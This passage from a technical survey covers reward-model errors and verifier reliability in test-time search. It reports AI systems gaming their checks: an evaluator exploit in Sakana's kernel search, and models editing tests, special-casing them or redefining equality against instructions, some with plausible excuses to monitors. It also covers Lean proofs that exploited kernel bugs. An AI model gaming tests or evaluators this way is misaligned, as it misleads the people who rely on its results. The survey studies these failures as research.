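The results fit the formula but hardly test it, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure D or σ. They suggest that D/σ may be at least 2.33 for a process reward model, since the search still helped at width 4. One run on one subject at that width took about a week on a single processor, so they did not try wider beams, and the turning point for the better scorer, if there is one, is unknown.

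They also examined 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and wrongly at width 4. The wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores. But a wider search picks better-scoring solutions whether they are right or wrong, so this pattern would appear even with a good scorer. A fairer test would include questions where the wider search corrected a mistake.

### Does crossing the limit do harm?

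The formula marks the point at which the best wrong candidate outscores the right one on average. This makes selection unreliable, but not necessarily harmful. The same assumptions give the probability that the right candidate has the highest score:

| D/σ | Candidates | Right candidate has the top score | Random choice picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 2.33 | 16 | 70% | 6% |
| 3 | 91 | 69% | 1% |
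| 1 | 16 | 26% | 6% |

The first three rows are at or just above the limit, and the last is far above it. In every row, choosing by score is much better than choosing at random. As with best-of-N under normal errors of equal size, a higher score is always better evidence of quality.

The success rate at D/σ = 1 falls from 63% to 26% only because the model has a single right candidate, however large the pool is. In an actual search, drawing more candidates also produces more right ones. If a quarter of the candidates are right on average and D/σ is 1, the chance that the top-scored candidate is right is 25% for N = 1, 45% for N = 4, 64% for N = 16 and 77% for N = 64. Accuracy keeps rising well past the supposed limit of 2.6.

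Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is cautious because it assumes only one right candidate. They add that beam search keeps k candidates, so it loses the right one only if at least k wrong ones outscore it. With D/σ = 2.33 and N = 16, a beam of width 4 keeps the right candidate 94% of the time. Even so, if every stage offered exactly one right candidate, a ten-stage search would keep the right one at every stage only about half the time.

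If wider search really reduces accuracy, independent normal errors of equal size cannot be the cause. The scorer might systematically overrate some kind of bad step, as the translation score overrated stopping early, or its errors might be larger on wrong steps than on right ones. Reducing random noise would not correct systematic overrating, so developers need to know which kind of error they have.

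### Backtracking

One way to limit the damage is to follow the ranking less strictly. Yu and colleagues tried selecting partial solutions at random, with higher-scored ones more likely to be chosen. Compared with always keeping the top eight, this raised the share of stages at which a valid partial solution survived by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. The gains were largest on levels missing from the training data. They did not test whether final answers improved.

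Rohatgi and colleagues also let the search return to earlier steps. Their method, VGB, treats all possible partial answers as a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a step, and each leaf is a finished answer. VGB takes a random walk on this tree, moving down by adding a step or up by deleting the last one.

At each move, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it chooses between the neighbouring positions according to their weights:

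- Each possible next step has a weight equal to its probability under the reference model multiplied by the score of the partial answer it would create.
- Going back has a weight equal to the score of the current partial answer.

Suppose the current partial answer scores 0.4 and has two equally likely continuations. If these score 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.3 and 0.1, and going back has a weight of 0.4, so when the walk moves, it goes back half of the time. If both continuations score only 0.1, their weights are 0.05 each, and the walk goes back in 80% of its moves. The continuations' low scores indicate that the current partial answer was overrated, and the walk tends to leave it.

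The method also prevents errors in intermediate scores from accumulating. In the long run, the walk moves between a partial answer and an answer one step longer equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the longer answer's probability under the reference model multiplied by its score. A finished answer is linked only to the partial answer one step shorter, so the walk visits it in proportion to its probability multiplied by its final score. Intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes, but not which finished answers it favours.

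A search that only moves forward lacks this protection. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, each step is *a*, *b* or *c*, and any answer without a *c* is acceptable, so *a* and *b* should be equally common. If the scorer overrates every partial answer ending in *a* by 10%, a forward sampler picks *a* in 52.4% of steps. Over 10,000 steps, it produces about 5,240 *a*'s instead of 5,000, almost five standard deviations too many. With an exact final score, VGB removes this bias.

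The guarantee requires the intermediate scores to be correct within a constant factor. The number of moves then grows with the square of the number of steps, so a solution of 100 steps needs on the order of 10,000 moves instead of 100. If the walk stops at an unfinished answer, the software has to run it again. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for scores that are accurate only on average, with a much higher bound on the computation required.

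VGB also depends on the final score. If that score comes from a flawed reward model, the walk will favour the flawed answers that the model scores too highly. But VGB samples finished answers in proportion to their scores instead of picking the highest-scoring one, so it selects less strongly for extreme scores than best-of-N does.

The experiments were small. One used the language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B to write test cases for Python functions. Compared with forward sampling, backtracking brought the lengths of the test cases closer to the intended distribution, reducing the error from 92 to 70 on the researchers' measure. The test cases were about equally varied with both methods. To save time, the researchers stopped each walk at the first finished answer, which the theory does not cover. They did not test the method on mathematical reasoning.

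### Filtering out rare steps

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a different error, which comes from estimating probabilities with too few samples. Its beam search scores partial answers by the reference model's probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. The search does not have access to the exact probabilities, so it estimates them by sampling N next tokens from each partial answer and counting how often each one appears.

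Suppose the right token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each of the first two positions. All the other first tokens are far rarer, but together they make up almost all of the probability. With N = 10,000, the right first token appears about 10 times, while thousands of wrong ones appear exactly once. The search estimates the probability of each of these wrong tokens as 1 in 10,000, which is far too high.

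If each wrong token has two equally likely continuations, the search estimates the probability of each resulting two-token path as 0.00005, and that of the right path as 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The wrong paths therefore fill the beam, although the right path is the most probable. He and colleagues prove that if the right token has a probability of 1/C at each step, there are cases in which ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half of the time unless N exceeds C²/16, which is 62,500 in this example.

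Their remedy is to discard every token whose estimated probability is below a threshold before ranking the paths. A threshold of 1 in 2,000 would remove every token that appears fewer than five times in the 10,000 draws, but would keep the right token about 97% of the time. With a suitable threshold, the number of draws needed grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C². The ideal threshold depends on the unknown probability of the right token, so in practice they use a fixed fraction of the highest estimated probability at that point.

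The guarantee assumes that, at every length, the beginning of the right answer is more probable than any other beginning by a clear margin. Without this assumption, a beam of width 1 can lose the right answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many tokens it draws. The translation systems that scored an empty sentence highest also violated it, and filtering out rare tokens would not have changed which output scored highest.

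Filtering also does not correct errors in the final reward model. He et al. show that the resulting loss is at most 2e√M plus the reward model's error on the best answer, where e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers and M is 1 divided by the probability that the reference model writes the right answer in one attempt. If each token has an 80% chance of being right and e = 0.01, the first term is 0.06 for 10 tokens. For 40 tokens it exceeds 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Drawing more tokens or widening the beam does not reduce the first term.

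He and colleagues tested the filter on 500 problems that required multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, using the language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At a beam width of 2, accuracy was 38.8% with filtering and 37.2% without it, a difference of eight problems. Best-of-N reached 33.2% with a similar budget. Widening the beam to 8 raised accuracy to 53.6% without filtering and 55.0% with a mild filter, but the strictest filter reduced it to 30.0%. The researchers chose the filter settings that performed best on these same problems, so the small gains from filtering are probably somewhat overstated.

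## Searching against tests, evaluators and proof checkers

A verifier can also be an ordinary program, such as a test suite, a script that times some code, or a proof checker. Such a program applies fixed rules and has no training data, so new answers can't differ from what it was trained on. It also doesn't give an answer a higher score for looking polished, as the reward models that misjudged Python programs may have done. It can still accept wrong answers, because its rules rarely cover everything people want.

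### The ceiling set by false positives

Many searches against a test suite keep drawing answers until one passes. A wrong answer that passes is a false positive. Let p be the probability that a single attempt is correct and f the probability that a wrong answer passes, and suppose that every correct answer passes. The accuracy of the accepted answer follows in three steps:

1. An attempt is correct and passes with probability p.
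2. An attempt is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p) f.
3. After a failed attempt, the search draws again with the same probabilities. An answer accepted on the thousandth attempt is therefore as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first.

accuracy of the accepted answer = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

| Chance that one attempt is correct | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
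| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes the tests, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct. If 2% of attempts are correct (p = 0.02) and 5% of wrong answers pass (f = 0.05), the search returns a correct answer 2% of the time with one attempt, 15% with up to 10 and 28% with up to 50, approaching a limit of 29%. The rate levels off rather than falling because the test suite gives every passing answer the same score, so a larger budget does not favour wrong ones.

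A second check can greatly raise the ceiling. If another test suite also passed 5% of wrong answers, independently of the first, only 0.25% of them would pass both, and the ceiling would rise from 29% to 89%. The real gain is usually smaller, because a wrong program often passes two test suites for the same reason. For example, both suites may lack a test for an empty list.

### Why the best number of attempts can be small

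Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems that each have an extended version with many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to decide which programs were correct.

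In one problem, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also turned each number into a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues suspect this is because weaker models understand the problems less well. But the formula predicts the same pattern even if f is equal for all models, because a smaller p alone lowers the ceiling. Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor.

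They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. A correct program counted as a gain of 1, a wrong program that passed as a loss of up to 8, and no program as 0. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was at most 5 for all four models in this comparison, even with no penalty for computation.

Extra attempts become less reliable because problems differ in difficulty. The search solves most easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B with a simple model in which 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard. One attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and wrong programs pass 25% of the time. These figures give the following results:

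| Attempt | Search ends here with a correct program | Search ends here with a wrong program | Share of programs accepted here that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

Another attempt is worth making only if the chance of a correct program exceeds the chance of a wrong one multiplied by the loss a wrong one causes. With a loss of 1, the best number of attempts is 2. With a loss of 4 it is 1, and with a loss of 10 it is better not to try.

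If the loss is 4, then on a scale from 0 to 1 a correct program earns a true reward of 1, returning no program earns 0.8 and a wrong program earns 0. The average true reward falls from 0.82 with one attempt to 0.79 with up to two and 0.72 with unlimited attempts. This is over-optimisation, because the share of problems with a passing program rises towards 100% as the true reward falls. If a wrong program is no worse than none, the true reward never falls, and accuracy rises from 56% to 72%.

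The best number of attempts varies between models. For Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose slowly, so it could make far more attempts when the loss was small. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and tests written by people. Tests written by a language model might also reject correct programs, which would lower the ceiling further.

### Flaws in the evaluator

Some evaluators also rank the answers that pass, for instance by speed. A false positive can then outrank every correct answer. For example, a program that passes the correctness check without doing any work may be the fastest of all. A larger search is more likely to find such a program, so accuracy can fall as the search grows instead of levelling off.

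Sakana AI had a similar problem in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The search maximised speed, and the company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outside testers could not confirm these speedups.

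*AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces a correction in which Sakana AI said that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. The exploit let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A reader who tested the kernels had discovered the problem. The company apologised, closed many of the loopholes and began to revise its results.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for such kernels, lists several common tricks. In one, the kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its output from memory that already holds a suitable result. In another, the model writes a new kernel but calls an existing routine instead.

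Evaluator exploits are older than language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to land a simulated aircraft. The algorithm got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator treated it as zero.

Evolutionary search with language models can find very rare flaws in an evaluator because it can try so many candidates. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied one such system, AlphaEvolve, to 67 mathematical problems. A language model repeatedly rewrites the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the new versions. In the mode they used most, each program is itself a search that can examine millions of mathematical objects, so a run with a few thousand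 programs can try billions.

Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere on an interval, but the evaluator checks only 1,000 evenly spaced points. If negative values improve the score, the search can add narrow dips below zero between those points. The function will then get an excellent score without meeting the condition.

In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, the mathematician is responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics. In its introductory example, the evaluator rejects malformed outputs and can subtract a small penalty for numerical instability. A stricter check after the search also helps. In one of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it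 correct, and a third put the proof into a form a computer could check.

Developers can also look for exploits by hiding some tasks from the agent. If a program's score improves on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones, the search has probably exploited the evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this method to thousands of runs by three frontier models on GPU kernels and algorithms.

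### Attempts, reasoning effort and cheating

The formula for the ceiling assumes that f stays fixed. If a model can see the tests and learns why its last attempt failed, it may start writing programs that pass without being correct, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. In that case, f rises with the number of attempts.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often models cheat on tests. They altered the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that detects prime numbers to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were flawed. No program that followed the instructions could pass, so any pass meant the model had cheated.

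When researchers altered one test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on real software projects, but on only 2.9% of self-contained programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests, although the researchers had forbidden it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

The table shows how changes to the set-up affected cheating on the software-project tasks, this time with two tests that contradicted each other.

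| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several submissions, with feedback, instead of one | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Looser instructions | GPT-5 | 54% | 66% |
| Looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | o3 | 49% | 12% |

More attempts therefore increased cheating, but by less than the option to stop reduced it. Extra attempts also raised the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80% to 83%. That gain and the 5-point rise in cheating come from different tasks, so they do not show whether extra attempts help or harm overall. In ordinary use, most tests agree with the instructions.

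Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero but also made the models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and stopped models from editing them, but did not stop other kinds of cheating. Language models used as a second check caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the software projects, where some models gave plausible excuses for their code.

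When a task was easier in its original form, models cheated more on the altered version. But in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, false positives were more common on hard problems. The difference makes sense if many of those false positives were accidental, since deliberate cheating requires a model to understand the code well enough to get around the tests.

The evidence on reasoning effort is weaker. Zhong and colleagues kept effort fixed. In the blog post *reward hacking*, julienp gave hard Python problems to about 80 open-weight models and found that reasoning models cheated far more than others. But reasoning models also differ in their training, so longer reasoning may not be the cause. A better test would vary the reasoning effort of a single model.

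Models also cheat on tasks that can be solved. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, recorded explicit reward hacking by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that such loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, because they put models that keep to the intended task at a disadvantage.

### Proof checkers

Mathematical proof is the clearest case in which a program can check nearly everything that matters. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, uses a small program called the kernel to check every step.

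If a checker never accepts an invalid proof, then f = 0 and the ceiling is 100%, however small p is. A search can fail a million times without making the proof it finds less trustworthy. Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true, which matters because AI systems now write very long ones. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

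On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It has 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. They gave four reasons:

- The theorem uses the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had carefully vetted.
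- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the use of added axioms, which could make any statement provable.

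### Bugs in the checker

A bug in a proof checker's kernel could cause it to accept a small fraction of invalid proofs, and a large search might find the bug. If one attempt in a million produced a valid proof and one in ten million produced an invalid proof that exploited the bug, about 9% of accepted proofs would be invalid. If the theorem were false, every accepted proof would be invalid.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof passed Lean's kernel because the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions.

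Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The disproof also exploited a different bug in nanoda, a separately written checker, which let it pass a week-old version. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

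Experts disagreed about what the case showed about the value of independent checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof had needed two distinct bugs. He also reported that an AI-assisted search for other mistakes in Lean's kernel had found several, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is good evidence that a second checker helps, although the search was designed to find bugs, not to deceive both checkers.

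Lean has since added a stronger safeguard, a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A bug in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause an error, so the developers also made con-ron, a version in another programming language. Both checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

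Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* of not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. There is still reason for caution, because the models that cheated on software tests had been told not to.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement that someone has written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). This mistake would prevent a proof, but one that made the statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because a search could then succeed without proving the intended theorem.

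A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 AI-generated papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper.

OpenAI published a written proof about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument. If the Lean statement of the theorem is faithful, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check does not confirm the written proof. They warn that an AI system translating mathematics into Lean could change the meaning to get its code accepted.

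Finalising the statement before the search starts prevents this. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge released the proof, so the search could not have influenced it. Other theorems are harder to state. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has proved in Lean, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully.

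## Making scores mean what they say: calibration and its limits

A proof checker only accepts or rejects, but a reward model returns a number, which users often read as a probability of success. The model is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are correct, so that among many answers scored 0.8, about 80% are correct. Correcting poor calibration often doesn't change which answer a search returns, and so doesn't reduce over-optimisation.

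### Measuring calibration

Park and colleagues use two common measures, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

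Suppose a reward model scores ten answers. It gives five of them 0.9, and three of these are correct. It gives the other five 0.3, and one of these is correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, so the ECE is their average, 0.2. The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same ten answers.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
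| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |

In the second row, each score equals the share of correct answers in its group. The Brier score is still 0.20, because a prediction of 0.6 never equals an outcome of 0 or 1. In the third row, every answer gets the overall average. The ECE is again perfect, but these scores are useless for choosing between answers.

Like ranking accuracy, both measures average over all answers, so they can miss errors among the top scores. Errors on the top 1% of answers can add at most 0.01 to the ECE, but best-of-64 picks from that 1% almost half the time. The tail excess that Gui and colleagues use measures those answers directly.

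### Why rescaling leaves best-of-N unchanged

Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.2 improves both measures, but the first group still outranks the second. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so it returns the same answers as before, and no rescaling that keeps the order can change the peak budget.

Temperature scaling, one of the most popular corrections, is a rescaling of this kind. It divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which pulls overconfident predictions towards 0.5. The constant could even differ between prompts without changing which answer best-of-N picks, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt.

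The argument does not apply to searches that add or average several scores. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has 0.75 and 0.7. The second has the higher average, 0.725 against 0.70. Squaring every step score keeps the steps in the same order but gives the first solution the higher average, 0.530 against 0.526. Rescaling a process reward model's scores can therefore change which solution is chosen when the search averages over steps.

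### Recalibration that changes the order

A different correction replaces each score with the average true reward of answers at that score. In the earlier example with a bad region in the top 2%, the new scores are 0.5 for the lower half, 0.8 for the middle region and 0.2 for the top 2%, so the bad answers now rank last instead of first.

With ties broken at random, best-of-N now returns an answer from the middle region whenever the candidates include one. The chance that they include none is 0.52^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows.

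| N | True reward, original scores | True reward, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| 4 | 0.735 | 0.778 |
| 16 | 0.634 | 0.800 |
| 64 | 0.365 | 0.800 |

The fall disappears because, after recalibration, a higher score always means a better answer on average. The true reward still cannot exceed 0.8, since recalibration does not separate good and bad answers that had the same original score.

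Isotonic regression, another standard method, fits the best curve that never falls as the original score rises, so it cannot move the bad answers to last place. It merges them with the region below, giving the whole upper half a score of 0.776. The true reward at N = 16 is also 0.776 if the software breaks ties at random, but it drops back to 0.634 if the software breaks them by the original score.

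Getting enough labels is difficult. A random sample of 100 labelled answers contains only about two from the top 2%, and 13% of such samples contain none. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and 20% of those in the bad region are right. Two labelled answers from that region then have a 36% chance of including at least one right answer, which would make the region look at least as good as the lower half. Reducing the standard error of the estimate to 0.1 takes about 16 labels from the region, which means labelling about 800 random answers.

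Developers can reduce the number of labels they need by scoring 800 answers and labelling only the top 16. If the bad region covered only the top 0.2%, they would have to generate and score about 8,000 answers to find 16. Khalaf and colleagues, who need similar data to choose a search budget, suggest getting the labels from a language model or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. This is cheaper than human labelling, but the correction will not remove any mistakes that the labelling model shares with the original reward model.

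The correction in the example also assumes that the bad region begins at the same quantile for every prompt. If the highest scores mislead on some prompts and are informative on others, one correction for all prompts will demote good answers along with bad ones.

### Using probabilities to decide how many answers to draw

Calibrated probabilities are useful for decisions that depend on the size of a score, such as whether to answer at all. With the values used earlier (1 for a correct program, 0.8 for no answer and 0 for a wrong program), a system should return its best program only when the chance that it is correct exceeds 80%. The system can't tell whether this is so just from ranking that program above the others.

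Another decision is how many answers to draw. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and C the desired probability that at least one attempt does. Park and colleagues derive the necessary number in three steps:

1. All N independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N.
2. This must be no more than 1 − C.
3. Taking logarithms and solving for N gives the rule below, rounded up to a whole number.

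N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 0.95, a question with p = 0.5 needs 5 attempts and one with p = 0.1 needs 29. If the system mistakes 0.1 for 0.5, it makes only 5 attempts and finds a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Mistaking 0.5 for 0.1 leads to 24 unnecessary attempts but doesn't lower the chance of finding a correct answer.

The rule assumes that the verifier always picks a correct answer if there is one, so it ignores over-optimisation. At p = 0.02 it gives 149 attempts, which may be far beyond the peak budget. It also assigns the largest budgets to hard questions, on which verifiers are often least reliable.

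### Overconfident process reward models

Park and colleagues tested whether process reward models estimate p well enough, where p is the probability that a particular language model will reach the right answer by continuing from a partial solution. A process reward model normally gets no information about which language model will continue, so it gives a partial solution the same score whether that model is strong or weak.

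The researchers used six language models and two sets of problems: 500 competition problems from MATH and 60 harder ones from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Their main process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, consistently overestimated success, especially for weaker language models on MATH. The ECE was worse on AIME than on MATH for five of the six language models, and almost all of the squared error on AIME came from scores that were too high.

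To correct the scores, the researchers took 500 other MATH problems and had each language model write eight solutions to each problem. The same model then wrote eight continuations from every step, and the share that reached the right answer served as an estimate of p. The researchers then used quantile regression to train a small set of additional weights in the process reward model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of p. For the 10% quantile, training penalises each unit of overestimation nine times as heavily as a unit of underestimation, so the true p should fall below the prediction only about 10% of the time. A low quantile suits the sampling rule because overestimating p is worse than underestimating it.

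| Language model | ECE on MATH, before | After | ECE on AIME, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

An error of 0.004 is easy to achieve here because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems in one attempt. A constant prediction near zero would also have a very low error.

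Three other methods worked less well than retraining the model, particularly on AIME: temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. These methods use only the score, while the retrained model can also take account of the type of question and how far the solution has progressed.

The researchers then applied the sampling rule with C = 0.99 and at most 64 attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

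| Problems | Language model | One attempt | Best-of-64 | Rule with original scores | Rule with recalibrated scores | Share of 64 attempts used after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 64% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 23% |
| MATH | R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6 | 86.4 | 75.7 | 85.7 | 31% |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1 | 26.7 | 14.3 | 18.0 | 96% |

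With the original scores, the rule allowed about one attempt per MATH problem, so the search gained nothing. With C = 0.99, the rule stops at one attempt only when p is at least 0.99, so the process reward model rated almost every question as near-certain to be solved before the language model had written anything. Recalibration kept most of the benefit of best-of-64 on MATH while using much less compute. On AIME it saved almost no compute, and with only 60 problems the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

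Recalibration did not improve the ranking in this experiment, because the researchers used the recalibrated scores only to set N and the original scores to choose the answer. Even a well-calibrated reward model can rank answers poorly. They judged ReasonEval, another of their process reward models, fairly well calibrated from the start, but best-of-64 with its scores solved only 62.8% of MATH problems with R1-Qwen-7B, against 75.6% for a single attempt. Best-of-64 with the overconfident Qwen model's scores solved 86.4%.

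In beam search, the recalibrated scores cut the number of generated steps by up to about 75%. With R1-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4% while the search used 40% of the budget. A narrower search may have avoided some harmful selection, but the researchers could run each experiment only once.

### Predicting how far to trust each score

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of p. If the true value is 0.05, all eight will fail about two-thirds of the time, giving a training label of 0. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a process reward model called BetaPRM to account for this noise.

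For each step, BetaPRM predicts a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the possible values of p between 0 and 1. Two numbers determine it. The mean μ serves as the usual score, and the concentration κ measures how tightly the curve gathers around the mean. The standard deviation is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.8, σ is 0.18 at a concentration of 4 and 0.04 at a concentration of 99. Two steps can therefore have the same score even though a search should rely on one step's score much more than the other's.

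The training data record how many of 16 continuations succeeded from each step. Training raises the probability that the predicted distribution assigns to that count, so a confident and wrong prediction is penalised more heavily than a cautious one. A further penalty discourages high concentration where the mean differs from the observed share of successes.

To choose among candidates, Li and colleagues average the step scores and subtract a penalty that depends on the share of steps with a large σ. Unlike the rescalings above, this penalty can change the order of the candidates. They tested the method on four sets of mathematics questions, most of which involve images, with 16 answers per question. Compared with standard process reward models built on the same four base models, accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points. Both the training method and the selection rule differed,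 so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. BetaPRM was about as good as the standard models at detecting wrong steps.

They also used σ to decide when to stop. Their method generates candidates in batches and gives each a range of plausible scores. It stops when the bottom of the leading candidate's range is above the top of every other candidate's range. Otherwise it takes the strongest of the other candidates, cuts it off at a weak or uncertain step and writes new continuations from there.

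This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than best-of-16 and was slightly more accurate in all eight comparisons. Without early stopping, accuracy was lower than with best-of-16 in six comparisons and equal in two. Li and colleagues suggest that the additional candidates led an imperfect scorer to make worse choices. That would be a mild form of over-optimisation, though most of the differences were about one point or less.

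### Predicting the whole range of success probabilities

Quantile regression requires developers to choose the quantiles before training, and the model can produce inconsistent predictions, such as a 90% quantile below the 50% quantile. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems by predicting a complete quantile curve that cannot fall as the quantile level rises.

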